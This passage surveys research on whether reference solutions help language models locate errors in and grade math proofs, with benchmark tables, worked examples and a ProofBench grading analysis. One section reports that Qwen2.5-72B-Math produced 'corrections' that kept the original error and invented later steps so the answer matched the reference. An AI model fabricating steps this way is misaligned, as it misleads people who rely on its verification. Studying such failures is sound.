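*Ask-Before-Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the solution route matters. The researchers took 200 grade-school word problems with conventional solutions and had GPT-4o write alternatives by rearranging the arithmetic, for example by factoring an expression. A graduate student picked the best alternative for each problem. The researchers made four flawed copies of every solution, each with a different type of error, for a total of 2,000 candidates including the originals. A model scored a point if it identified both the faulty step and the type of error, or recognised that a solution was correct.

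Without a reference, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.9% on the conventional solutions and 52.7% on the alternatives. With the conventional solution as the reference for both, it scored 84.0% and 59.4%, so the gap grew from about 7 points to about 25. When the reference for each alternative used the same method as the candidate, the score on alternatives rose to 81.6%, which reduced the gap to about 2 points. The other four large models showed a similar pattern.

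A reference that took a different route raised the score on alternative solutions for nine of the ten models that Li and colleagues tested, though by much less than a matching reference did. But four-fifths of the candidates were flawed, so a model's combined score could have risen because it caught more errors, even if it also rejected more valid alternatives. The alternatives were also mild, since rearranging a sum is a smaller change than counting the numbers that are divisible by neither 2 nor 3.

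Many developers try to prevent false alarms through instructions. The prompt in *OPV* (2025) describes reference solutions as guides that may have gaps, and tells the model not to reject an answer for taking a different approach. Rizvi and colleagues also intend their method to accept valid alternatives, but their prompt is riskier because it has the model label a step as incorrect if it doesn't match the reference, and lists "no step match" as an error type. Instructions may not be enough, though. Li and colleagues' prompt for blind checking told the models to accept any reasonable solution, and the models still did worse on alternative solutions.

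Another option is to supply several references, as *RefGrader* (2025) does for competition proofs. It points out that a model that can solve a problem one way can't necessarily assess an attempt to solve it another way.

### Locating errors with and without a reference

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested whether a reference helps models find the first wrong step. They used two sets of flawed solutions. VtG, created by Daheim and colleagues, has 1,002 solutions to grade-school word problems, and teachers marked the first wrong step in each. The PRM800K test set has 2,077 solutions to harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. The solutions average 5.9 steps in VtG and 13.3 in PRM800K.

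Six models tried to find the first wrong step in candidate solutions under three conditions. In the first, they received only the problem and the candidate. In the second, they also received the reference solution. In the third, they used the reference to write a corrected version of the candidate, changing only what was wrong, and then used that version in place of the reference. The table gives the percentage of solutions for which each model correctly identified the first wrong step.

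| Model | VtG, no reference | VtG, reference | VtG, corrected candidate | PRM800K, no reference | PRM800K, reference | PRM800K, corrected candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.1 | 58.0 | 64.2 | 24.5 | 34.2 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
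| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

Choosing a step at random would score 18.3% on VtG and 9.5% on PRM800K.

The title claims that models cannot spot errors "even when allowed to peek into the solution", which is a stronger claim than the results support. The reference improved the score in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by 4 to 15 points, and every model scored well above the random baseline even without it. Scores were still low with the reference, and no model located the first wrong step in more than 64.1% of the VtG solutions or 49.7% of the PRM800K ones.

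With the reference, 53% of GPT-4o's wrong predictions on VtG and 29% on PRM800K were one step away from the first wrong step. If those counted as correct, its scores would be about 83% and 60%.

When the models missed the first wrong step, they tended to name a much later one if the student had misunderstood the question, perhaps because a misreading can look harmless until it produces a number that conflicts with the reference. They tended to name a slightly earlier one if a quantity was missing or unnecessary.

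The test has two limitations. It could not measure false alarms because every candidate was flawed. Its prompt also asked only for a step number, so models that don't reason before answering could not work through the comparison first.

Daheim and colleagues had included correct solutions in their own tests and, like Pandit and colleagues, found that models were better at judging whether a solution was correct than at locating the first wrong step. With a reference, GPT-3.5's F1 score for the verdict rose from 0.59 to 0.97, but its score for locating the first wrong step rose only from 0.42 to 0.61. For Llama 3 70B, the verdict score rose from 0.66 to 0.89 and the location score from 0.56 to 0.70. The verdict scores are probably too high, because the correct solutions in the test were rephrased versions of the reference solutions. The test would therefore rarely have included a valid solution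 that used a different method.

### Correcting the candidate first

A corrected candidate can help more than the original reference because it follows the student's solution up to the error. In one of Srivatsa and colleagues' examples, a space station has 72 rooms in three identical cylinders, each with 12 bedrooms, 7 bathrooms and an unknown number of kitchens. The reference finds the total number of kitchens by dividing 72 by 3 to get 24 rooms per cylinder, subtracting 19 to get 5 kitchens, and multiplying by 3 to get 15. The student calls the number of kitchens per cylinder x, correctly solves 57 + 3x = 72 to get x = 5, and then gives 5 as the total for the station. Most of the student's steps have no counterpart in the reference. The corrected version keeps the first five steps and changes only the sixth, so the first difference is the error.

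The same method would work for the 68 candidate. A corrected version would leave step 1 alone, change step 2 to "1, 7, 13, …, 97, which is 17 numbers", and carry the change through to 100 − 33 = 67. Comparing the two versions is then almost mechanical. However, the model had to find the missing 1 to write the correction, so most of the error detection happens before the comparison. Knowing that the count must be 33 makes this easier, because the model can keep revising the lists until they give that total.

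Srivatsa and colleagues' measurements of wording support this explanation. They scored how closely the reference covers the meaning of each candidate up to its first error. On PRM800K, the original references scored 85.1, and the corrected candidates from five of the six models scored between 93.0 and 95.9.

They then trained a statistical model, a random forest, to predict from features of the problem and solution whether a language model would find the error. The similarity score was the most important feature, with 17.9% of the total importance, while whether the language model had solved the problem itself accounted for 1.1%. These percentages measure how much the forest relied on each feature, not how many more errors better alignment would find. Such scores also tend to be higher for features with many possible values than for yes-or-no ones, such as whether a model solved the problem.

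A separate test gives further evidence that the ability to solve a problem is only weakly related to the ability to locate the error in a solution. Srivatsa and colleagues measured this association with phi, which is 0 when two yes-or-no variables are unrelated. It was never higher than 0.134 for any model, dataset or condition. This is surprising because the judges in *No Free Labels* were close to chance without a reference on questions they had failed, but the tasks differ. Those judges had to decide whether a solution was correct, while the models in this test could assume it was wrong and only had to locate the error.

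The benefit of correcting the candidate may not come entirely from better alignment. Writing a correction also lets the model work through the solution, which the other two conditions did not, and Srivatsa and colleagues didn't test a long written comparison with the original reference. Li and colleagues' results better isolate the effect of alignment because their matching references were ready in advance. Switching from the conventional reference to a matching one raised GPT-4o's score on alternative solutions from 53.3% to 73.8%. This is close to a best case, because they made the flawed candidates by inserting errors into those same matching solutions.

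### Forcing the steps to fit the answer

Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model trained to solve mathematical problems, did worse on VtG with the reference than without it, and fell almost to the random baseline when it wrote its own corrections. It solved 83% of the VtG problems. But when Srivatsa and colleagues had people check a sample of each model's corrections, only about 70% of Qwen's were correct, compared with at least 93% for every other model.

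In one VtG problem, James turned 27 three years ago, and in five years Matt will be twice James's age. James will then be 35 and Matt 70, so Matt is now 65. The student called Matt's age x and wrote 2(x + 5) = 35, which makes James twice as old as Matt. Qwen's "corrected" version starts from x + 5 = 35/2, which is the same mistake in another form. It then multiplies both sides by 2 but gets 70 on the right instead of 35, which leads to x = 30. Finally, it adds 5 to get x + 5 = 35 and subtracts 5 to get x = 65.

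The correction reaches the right answer only because Qwen left the original error in place and introduced new ones after it. Anyone comparing the correction with the student's solution would see no real change at the faulty equation and would take the next step, where 35 has become 70, for the first error. Qwen solved the problem easily when given only the question, so missing knowledge does not explain its failure to fix the equation. Srivatsa and colleagues suggest that it made up the later steps to make the final answer match the reference.

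The same thing could happen with the 68 candidate. A model could keep both lists, still find 32 numbers, and then write 100 − 32 − 1 = 67, giving an invalid reason for subtracting the extra 1. The answer would be right, but the first changed line would be step 4, two steps after the real error.

Checking the final answer can't catch a correction like this, so each of its steps needs checking too. It might also help to have the model locate the error before it writes a correction, as the prompt in *From Solver to Tutor* (2026) requires. The model judges every step and names the first wrong one. Its correction must then repeat everything before that step exactly, change the solution from there on, and not simply copy the reference. This commits the model to a location before it starts working towards the known answer, although it could still name the wrong step and make its correction fit.

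### Results from 2026

Newer models can locate errors much more accurately when they have a reference. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to find where small models first went wrong in several thousand solutions. The prompt included the reference solution, the final answer, and a statement that a valid method different from the reference is not an error. Theron first tested Claude on 200 solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark whose human labels mark the first wrong step. Claude identified the exact step in 85 of the 100 flawed solutions and was within one step in 94. It also accepted 97 of the 100 error-free ones.

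Half of the ProcessBench problems were at grade-school level and half came from MATH, so they were roughly as hard as the problems in Srivatsa and colleagues' datasets, where the best scores with a reference were 64% and 50%. The candidates and prompts differed, and Theron did not run the test without a reference, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the reference and how much from a better model.

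In the main experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 marked an error in 231 solutions that had reached the correct answer. Some of these solutions will contain errors that cancel out, but others may be valid solutions with an unusual route. Theron checked 30 of the model's labels by hand and agreed with 28, but took all 30 from solutions with wrong answers, so this check provides no evidence about the 231. If Claude Opus 5.5 rejected sound solutions as rarely as it did on ProcessBench, fewer than 60 of the 231 would be false alarms.

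The results for smaller models are much less encouraging. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) asked models of several sizes whether partial solutions were correct so far. Half of the partial solutions contained an error. When the models could see the full solution, they flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the flawed ones. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models flagged fewer than they did when they saw only the problem.

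This task removes two of the advantages that Srivatsa and colleagues' models had. The solutions are unfinished, so they have no final answer to compare with the reference. An unsure model can also say that there is no error, whereas Srivatsa and colleagues' prompt required it to name a step. Even so, the models here were given a correct solution and made little use of it to find errors.

The reference solution did help the models solve hard problems and recover when they had to continue from a flawed beginning. Solutions to different problems didn't have the same effect. But a model can recover without knowing what went wrong. Given the reference and the first three steps of the 68 candidate, it could abandon the lists, calculate 50 + 33 − 16 and arrive at 67 without noticing that the number 1 was missing.

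## Boundary cases, invalid reductions and misapplied lemmas

A boundary-case error occurs when an argument works in general but fails for an extreme or exceptional value. The 68 candidate's list, for example, is missing 1, the smallest number in the range. A misapplied lemma is a known result used in a proof where one of the lemma's conditions isn't met. An invalid reduction replaces the problem with a simpler or better-known one whose solution doesn't settle the original.

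A reference gives an explicit cue to such a flaw if it mentions the exceptional value, the condition or the reason the swap is allowed. It gives a silent cue if it handles the point correctly without comment, so that the only sign of the flaw is a small difference in wording or numbers. It may also give no cue.

### How verification papers classify errors

Kong and colleagues call a proof an "incomplete argument" if it omits a necessary case, boundary condition or key derivation. In one of their examples, a proof took limits of a distribution function at two points without showing that the function was continuous there. They call a false intermediate claim a "mathematical fact error." Some flaws fit both descriptions. For example, the claim that the square of every prime leaves remainder 1 when divided by 24 is false for 2 and 3, and any argument for it must have omitted those cases.

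*Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026) has finer categories for proofs about path-planning algorithms. Its logical errors include missing edge cases, overgeneralisation and reversed inequalities. Its "hallucination errors" include inserting an unsupported assumption and solving a narrower problem than the one posed, which is what many invalid reductions do. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) has a similar category called "premise smuggling", although its own experiments cover only eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

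In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Their labels include 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems, 12 conceptual errors (such as a wrong construction), 8 computational slips and 6 incomplete justifications. They planted logical gaps most often because these were easiest to control, so the counts don't show which errors are most common in practice.

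### Boundary cases

Suppose the problem is to find all primes whose squares leave remainder 1 when divided by 24. The candidate answer is "all of them", with this argument: "Since p² − 1 = (p − 1)(p + 1) and p is odd, the two factors are consecutive even numbers. One of them is a multiple of 4, so their product is a multiple of 8. One of p − 1, p and p + 1 is a multiple of 3, and it can't be p, because p is prime. The product is therefore a multiple of 24."

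This works for every prime from 5 upwards. But 2 isn't odd, and 3 is both prime and a multiple of 3. Their squares leave remainders 4 and 9. How well a reference exposes the gap depends on how it begins:

| First line of the reference | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|
| "The squares of 2 and 3 leave remainders 4 and 9, so let p be at least 5." | Both exceptions, with the values that refute the candidate |
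| "Let p be at least 5." | Small primes may matter, but the verifier has to test them |
| "Since p is odd and not a multiple of 3, …" | Very little, because the candidate assumes the same things |

The last version of the reference solution relies on an unstated assumption that the primes are larger. A verifier could treat agreement between this reference and the candidate as confirmation, and would then do worse than it would with no reference.

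A blind verifier can find this error if it tries p = 2. In one of their prompts for blind checking, Naik and colleagues tell the model to look for a simple counterexample to every lemma in a proof, using objects such as small integers. Other boundary cases are harder to guess. For example, few readers would test a distribution function at a jump unless something drew their attention to it.

A model may also supply the missing case itself. In one of Naik and colleagues' examples, GPT-OSS-120B invented a justification that filled a gap in an incomplete case analysis. The same model found the gap when their prompt asked it for repairs and told it to reject any proof that needed them. A reference that treats the missing case separately could also help the verifier find the gap, since it would look for the matching lines in the candidate and find none.

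A verifier that finds an omitted case must still judge how much the omission matters. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) have a model sort proposed errors into "substantial", "minor" and "not real". Omitting 2 and 3 is substantial because it makes the answer wrong. An induction that starts at n = 2 and never mentions an obvious case at n = 1 has only a minor gap. A reference solution seldom shows how serious an omission is, because it may treat important and trivial cases equally briefly.

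Ospanov and colleagues describe a solution in which an off-by-one error stopped the induction hypothesis from applying directly. Given the reference solution and the marking scheme, Gemini 3 Pro graded the solution 7 out of 7 in all 16 attempts, while the human grade was 5. In one attempt, it identified the error but treated it as a typo.

### Misapplied lemmas

If a prime n divides ab, then n divides a or b. This is false without the word "prime", since 6 divides 2 × 3 but neither 2 nor 3. The following proof that √12 is irrational uses the false version: "Suppose √12 = a/b in lowest terms. Then a² = 12b², so 12 divides a × a, and therefore 12 divides a. Writing a = 12c gives b² = 12c², so 12 divides b as well. This contradicts the choice of a/b."

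√12 is irrational, so the verifier can't find the error by checking the conclusion. The faulty step is "therefore 12 divides a", which doesn't follow from 12 dividing a². For example, 12 divides 6 × 6 but not 6. A correct solution has nearly the same structure: "a² = 12b², so 3 divides a². Since 3 is prime, 3 divides a. Writing a = 3c gives 3c² = 4b², so 3 divides b as well."

The words "since 3 is prime" are an explicit cue because they state the condition that 12 does not meet. If the reference omitted them, the only cue would be that it uses 3 where the candidate uses 12. A verifier instructed to accept other methods might reasonably treat that difference as a free choice.

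*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) describes a proof that OpenAI's o3 wrote for a 2022 Putnam problem and then graded with and without a reference solution and marking scheme. Without them, o3 judged the proof essentially correct and gave it 7 out of 7. With both, it gave the proof 1 out of 7 because it detected that an inequality fails when certain numbers are greater than 1 in absolute value. This is a single case, and it doesn't separate the effect of the reference from that of the marking scheme.

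Ospanov and colleagues give an example where having both still didn't help enough. The problem involves dividing cupcakes among people, and the correct solution uses Hall's theorem, which gives the condition for pairing every member of one group with a different member of another. The candidate solution set up the wrong pairing problem, between people and individual cupcakes, so applying the theorem proved nothing useful. The human grade was 0, while Gemini 3 Pro's grades averaged 5.25 out of 7 over 16 attempts. The model deducted marks for the faulty setup but gave full credit for the later steps, which looked right individually because the candidate cited the same theorem and followed the same outline as the reference.

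A verifier can sometimes detect a misapplied lemma from the candidate proof alone. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) discusses an attempted proof of a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. An early lemma establishes that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later step treats this lemma as establishing that all the nonzero elements of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second.

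Their method finds this error by splitting the proof into blocks, each with its premises, conclusion and argument. A model then checks the blocks one by one. Whenever a block uses an earlier result, the model must confirm that that result's premises hold. A reference solution would add little here, because its lemmas might be quite different and the mismatch is between two statements in the candidate proof.

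### Invalid reductions

Mathematicians write "without loss of generality" when they treat one case and the others follow by symmetry. Suppose a problem asks what signs (a − b)(b − c)(c − a) can take for real numbers a, b and c. The candidate writes, "Without loss of generality, a ≥ b ≥ c. The first two factors are then at least 0 and the third is at most 0, so the product is never positive." But a = 1, b = 2 and c = 0 give (−1)(2)(−1) = 2. The expression changes sign when a and b swap places, so the candidate can't assume one order and still cover every case.

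A correct reference solution might also use "without loss of generality": "Replacing a, b, c with b, c, a leaves the product unchanged, so without loss of generality a is the largest. If b ≥ c, the product is at most 0. If c ≥ b, it is at least 0." The first clause is an explicit cue because it states which symmetry the expression has. Without that clause, the verifier would have to notice that the reference assumes only that a is the largest, while the candidate also orders b and c. The reference's second case, which the candidate lacks, should help the verifier notice this difference.

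A proof that a computational problem is hard can fail because its reduction runs in the wrong direction. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every NP problem. One NP-hard problem is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Another is 3-colouring, the problem of deciding whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that linked points have different colours.

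A flawed proof that 3-colouring is NP-hard might read: "Given a network, write a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the network has a 3-colouring. Satisfiability is NP-hard, so 3-colouring is too." This shows only that 3-colouring is no harder than satisfiability. The same argument would imply that 2-colouring is NP-hard, although 2-colouring is easy because choosing the colour of one point in a connected part determines the colours of all the others in that part.

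The correct proof goes in the other direction: "Given a formula, build a network that has a 3-colouring exactly when the formula is satisfiable." A fast method for 3-colouring would then also solve satisfiability. The two proofs use almost the same words, and a program that aligned them by meaning would probably pair their first lines. The cue to the error is which object comes first. A verifier that can interpret this order should find the error at once, but one that only checks whether the candidate mentions satisfiability and includes an "exactly when" might pass it. If the reference only cites a textbook for the result, it provides no cue.

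### USAMO 2025 Problem 2

A proof attempt for Problem 2 of the 2025 USAMO can contain any of these three kinds of flaw. Ma and colleagues print a reference solution and a marking scheme for this problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes in their collection, and experts judged about 85% of them reasonable and high-quality.

The problem concerns a polynomial P of degree n with real coefficients, no repeated roots and P(0) ≠ 0. For some k with 1 ≤ k < n, every real polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one coefficient equal to zero. The task is to prove that P has a nonreal root.

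The reference argues by contradiction. With the omitted details filled in, it goes as follows:

1. Suppose that all the roots are real. Pick any k + 1 of them and multiply the corresponding factors to get a polynomial of degree k + 1. Anything that divides this polynomial also divides P, so the condition on zero coefficients still holds. It is therefore enough to treat the case n = k + 1.
2. Write P as (x + r₁)(x + r₂)…(x + rₙ), and let Pᵢ be P divided by x + rᵢ. Each of these n polynomials has degree k, so it has a zero coefficient. The first and last coefficients aren't zero, which leaves n − 2 positions. Two of the polynomials, say P₁ and P₂, must therefore have a zero in the same position, xᵐ.
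3. Let Q be P divided by both x + r₁ and x + r₂, and let bⱼ be the coefficient of xʲ in Q. Since P₁ = (x + r₂)Q and P₂ = (x + r₁)Q, both bₘ₋₁ + r₂bₘ and bₘ₋₁ + r₁bₘ equal zero. Subtracting gives (r₁ − r₂)bₘ = 0. Because r₁ and r₂ differ, bₘ = 0, and then bₘ₋₁ = 0.
4. A real polynomial with two consecutive zero coefficients cannot have roots that are all real and distinct. If it did, its derivatives would have the same property, because there is a root of the derivative between any two neighbouring roots (Rolle's theorem). But repeated differentiation eventually moves the two zeros to the end, which gives a double root at 0. Since the roots of Q are real and distinct, this is a contradiction.

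A candidate might replace step 1 with an invalid reduction: "We may assume that k = n − 1, because every divisor of degree n − 1 is a multiple of a divisor of degree k, and so it also has a zero coefficient." A blind reader could easily accept this, because it sounds like an inheritance argument and everything after it is correct. However, a multiple of a polynomial with a zero coefficient need not have one itself. For example, x² − 1 has no x term, but (x² − 1)(x − 2) = x³ − 2x² − x + 2 has no zero coefficients.

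The printed reference covers the reduction in one line: "By considering any k+1 roots of P, WLOG assume n=k+1." The candidate also reaches n = k + 1, but it keeps P and increases k, while the reference lowers the degree of the polynomial. This difference is the cue to the error. The reference doesn't explain why only its own reduction is valid, so the verifier has to work out that the condition passes from a polynomial to its divisors but not to its multiples.

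The marking scheme limits a proof to 6 out of 7 if it doesn't justify the reduction. That suits a candidate that copies the reference's line without explanation, but the invalid version gives a false reason and proves only a special case. A verifier could mistake the invalid version for the unexplained one and deduct only one point. Ma and colleagues found that their own grader sometimes made a similar mistake, treating a broken reduction as a missing justification even though it had the reference and the marking scheme. In one example, the entire reduction in a proof by DeepSeek-R1 depended on the claim that a certain function was never negative, which direct counterexamples disproved.

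A different candidate might misapply the lemma in step 4: "Each Pᵢ has a zero coefficient between two nonzero ones, so its roots can't all be real." This would finish the proof without steps 2 and 3. A blind reader might accept it because it resembles a true result. The polynomial must have a nonreal root if the coefficients on either side of the zero have the same sign, as in x² + 1, but not necessarily if their signs differ, as in x² − 1. The lemma in the reference explicitly requires two consecutive zeros, which is a cue to the error. Two steps of the reference also go to obtaining the second zero, which would be pointless if one were enough.

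A third candidate might state the two equations in step 3 and immediately conclude that bₘ and bₘ₋₁ are zero. Most blind readers would probably accept this, since two equations in two unknowns usually have one solution. The conclusion depends on r₁ and r₂ being different, which the problem guarantees, so the candidate only omits a fact that could have been cited.

The condition is still essential. Take P = (x − 1)²(x + 2)² and k = 3. Apart from constant multiples, the only cubics that divide P are x³ − 3x + 2 and x³ + 3x² − 4. Each has a zero coefficient, yet every root of P is real, so the theorem is false for polynomials with repeated roots. The proof fails at step 3 because the two polynomials with a zero in the same position can be identical, which leaves one equation instead of two.

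A reader without the reference could find the omission by checking where the proof uses each of the problem's conditions. The reference makes this check unnecessary because a note beside its equations states that the r's are nonzero and distinct. The marking scheme deducts one point for minor gaps and gives failure to use r₁ ≠ r₂ as its example, so the verifier knows what to look for and how many points to deduct.

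The reference omits the smallest case, k = 1. In this case, each Pᵢ has only a first and a last coefficient, and neither can be zero, so the contradiction arises before any two polynomials can share a position. A candidate solution that discusses positions without addressing this case has a harmless gap, which comparison with the reference wouldn't reveal.

### Flaws that a reference exposes less well

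A proof can consist entirely of true statements and still be circular. To show that sin x / x approaches 1 as x approaches 0, a candidate might use L'Hôpital's rule, which replaces each function with its derivative: "The derivative of sin x is cos x and the derivative of x is 1, so the limit is cos 0 = 1." But the usual proof that the derivative of sin x is cos x relies on this limit. A reference solution would probably avoid derivatives and compare areas to show that sin x / x lies between cos x and 1. It is unlikely to include the reason for avoiding derivatives, so a verifier might accept the candidate's argument as a valid, shorter proof.

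Gonzalez and colleagues say that language-model judges treat a proof as a "bag of valid mathematical statements". If so, matching steps to a reference could make circular arguments harder to catch, because each step would match something true. Barkallah and colleagues record which blocks of a proof depend on which others and forbid loops, so they don't need a reference to deal with circularity.

A missing converse is another flaw in which no single line is wrong. Suppose the task is to show that an integer is a difference of two squares exactly when it doesn't leave remainder 2 on division by 4. The candidate writes: "Squares leave remainder 0 or 1 on division by 4, so a difference of two squares leaves remainder 0, 1 or 3." This is correct but proves only half of the statement. The candidate must also show that every integer with one of these remainders is a difference of two squares, which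 follows from 2m + 1 = (m + 1)² − m² and 4m = (m + 1)² − (m − 1)².

If the reference proves the two halves separately, the second will have no counterpart in the candidate, and the verifier should detect the gap. But the reference might factor the difference as (a − b)(a + b) and state that an integer has this form exactly when it is a product of two even or two odd numbers. Both directions are then in the same sentence, so the candidate has no obviously missing section. The candidate also contains no wrong step, so a verifier that must identify the first one has none to report.

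A reference helps least when the error belongs to a method it doesn't use. A reference proof that √12 is irrational could count factors of 3. The number 3 appears an even number of times in the prime factorisation of a² and an odd number of times in that of 12b², so the two can't be equal. This proof doesn't depend on whether 12 divides a. In the divisibility problem, a reference that used another method at least showed that 68 was the wrong answer. For √12, the reference and the candidate reach the same true conclusion, so the reference doesn't even show that the candidate has an error.

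Ma and colleagues found such a case in a proof that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for a problem from the 2023 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad. The proof used an elaborate height function and depended on the paths in its construction not crossing, but Gemini never checked that they didn't. Their grader gave the proof too much credit despite having a reference solution and a marking scheme.

### Which flaws gain most from a reference?

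No published study appears to measure the gain from a reference separately for each class of flaw, although several have some of the necessary data. Srivatsa and colleagues had error-type labels for the VtG solutions, but they pooled the results with and without a reference when they analysed error types. In their random forest, error type accounted for 7.2% of the total importance and the error's position in the solution for 13.1%. They found a drift towards later steps for misread questions, but not for calculation or unit-conversion errors. Error type therefore seems to affect how well models locate an error, but these results don't show which types become easier to find with a reference.

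Kong and colleagues used detailed error categories but tested their verifiers only without references. Ospanov and colleagues labeled errors and tested verifiers both with a reference and marking scheme and with neither. However, they report how well the verifiers' grades agree with human grades across the whole set, not for each type of error. They also planted about 70 errors in 48 solutions, so when a solution has more than one error, a low grade doesn't show which one the verifier noticed.

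Any ranking of the classes is therefore an inference rather than a measurement. It starts from the difference between looking for an error and checking a suspected one. Nie and colleagues compared these tasks on research-level proofs using gpt-oss-120b. The model's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance), was 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged specific proposed errors. An explicit cue resembles a proposed error, so it leaves the verifier less to search for than an implicit one does.

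On this basis, a reference should help most with misapplied lemmas when it uses the same lemma and states its conditions, which are easy to check but easy to miss if nobody mentions them. Explicit boundary cases should come next. They are just as easy to check, but a blind verifier can find some of them by trying small values, so there is less room for improvement. A reference should help less with invalid reductions because writers often justify reductions in a single line, as in the USAMO reference. It should reveal a missing converse mainly when it has a separate section for the converse. It should help least with circular arguments and with errors in a solution that uses a different method from the reference.

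The order of the first two is especially uncertain. If blind verifiers rarely test small values, boundary cases could gain more than misapplied lemmas. Asking for such tests may not be enough. With Naik and colleagues' strictest prompt, which required rejecting any proof that didn't handle every edge case, among other demands, GPT-OSS-120B correctly identified the error in 108 of 140 flawed proofs. Those errors were of many kinds, so the figure doesn't show how many of the missed ones were boundary cases.

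A direct test would plant one flaw in each proof and have the same verifier check it with no reference, with a silent cue and with an explicit cue. It would also need to score the verifier's explanation. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) does this for checking without a reference. It distinguishes between missing the error, rejecting the proof but naming the wrong line, and finding the right line but misdescribing the error. The test would need valid proofs as well. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of 300 proofs in that study, including many correct ones, and a verifier like that would seem to need no reference if it were tested only on flawed proofs.

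## Grading proofs with a reference solution or a marking scheme

Mathematics competitions often grade proofs from 0 to 7, because a proof that lacks only one lemma deserves more points than one that makes no progress. A judge that grades this way has to find the errors in a proof and decide how many points to deduct for each. A reference solution helps mainly with finding errors, while a marking scheme also helps with deciding the deductions.

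### Measuring agreement between grades

Ma and colleagues divide the scale into four bands: 0 for an incorrect proof, 1 to 3 for partial progress, 4 to 6 for a nearly complete proof and 7 for a fully correct one. The table shows the grades that an expert and two judges gave four invented proofs.

| | Proof 1 | Proof 2 | Proof 3 | Proof 4 | Mean absolute error | Signed bias | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
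| Expert | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 | | | |
| Judge A | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 1.0 | +0.5 | 0.85 |
| Judge B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

The mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's grade and the expert's. Signed bias is the average of the judge's grade minus the expert's, so a positive bias means the judge grades too high on average. Judge B has the same small bias as Judge A, even though it ignores the proofs, because its positive and negative errors nearly cancel.

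Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) adapts Cohen's kappa to grades on a scale. It squares each difference between the judge's grade and the expert's, so being four points off counts sixteen times as much as being one point off. It then compares the average with the one expected by chance. Judge A's squared differences are 4, 1, 0 and 1, an average of 1.5. Pairing each of its four grades with each of the expert's four gives an average squared difference of 10, the value expected if Judge A assigned the same grades at random. Its QWK is therefore 1 − 1.5/10 = 0.85. For Judge B both averages are 7.5, so its QWK is 0.

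### ProofBench

Ma and colleagues built ProofBench from 145 problems set by six competitions between 2022 and 2025. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one proof per problem, and experts graded all 435 using a marking scheme for each problem. When two experts graded the same proof, their grades differed by at most one point 87.5% of the time.

Six models then graded the proofs with no extra context, with the reference solution, with the marking scheme, and with both. Each cell shows the mean absolute error, with the signed bias in brackets.

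| Judge | Neither | Reference | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.07 (−0.38) | 0.96 (−0.01) |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 (+1.03) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.06 (+0.30) |
| o4-mini | 1.91 (+1.57) | 1.50 (+0.95) | 1.23 (+0.31) | 1.37 (+0.76) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 (+1.50) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.34 (+0.63) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 (+2.58) | 2.74 (+2.45) | 1.30 (+0.42) | 1.36 (+0.73) |
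| GPT-4o | 3.00 (+2.61) | 2.37 (+1.89) | 1.83 (+1.00) | 2.20 (+1.82) |

All six judges graded too high when checking blind. The reference solution reduced each judge's error, and the marking scheme reduced it further. With both, o3 came within one point of the experts' grades on 76.5% of the proofs, compared with 49.5% when checking blind. ProofGrader, the judge that Ma and colleagues recommend, runs o3 five times with both and takes the median grade, which lowers the error slightly, to 0.93.

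The reference alone barely changed DeepSeek-R1's mean error, but it helped R1 tell better proofs from worse ones. Ma and colleagues measured how closely each judge's ranking of the three proofs of a problem matched the experts' ranking, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for a random order. R1's tau rose from 0.10 to 0.29 with the reference, and to 0.45 with the marking scheme. Even with the reference, R1 still gave most proofs too many points. The tau figures are rough because Ma and colleagues had to leave out problems where a judge gave all three proofs the same grade, which makes tau undefined.

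### Why a list of requirements can help more than a proof

A reference solution shows one way to prove the statement, but not which steps are essential or what an attempt is worth without them. The earlier candidate proved only half of the statement about differences of two squares. A marking scheme for that statement might give 3 points for ruling out remainder 2 and 4 points for writing every other integer as a difference of squares. A judge with this scheme has to look for work that earns the other 4 points and will find none, even if the reference covers both halves in one sentence. The scheme also allows other methods, since any valid construction would earn the 4 points.

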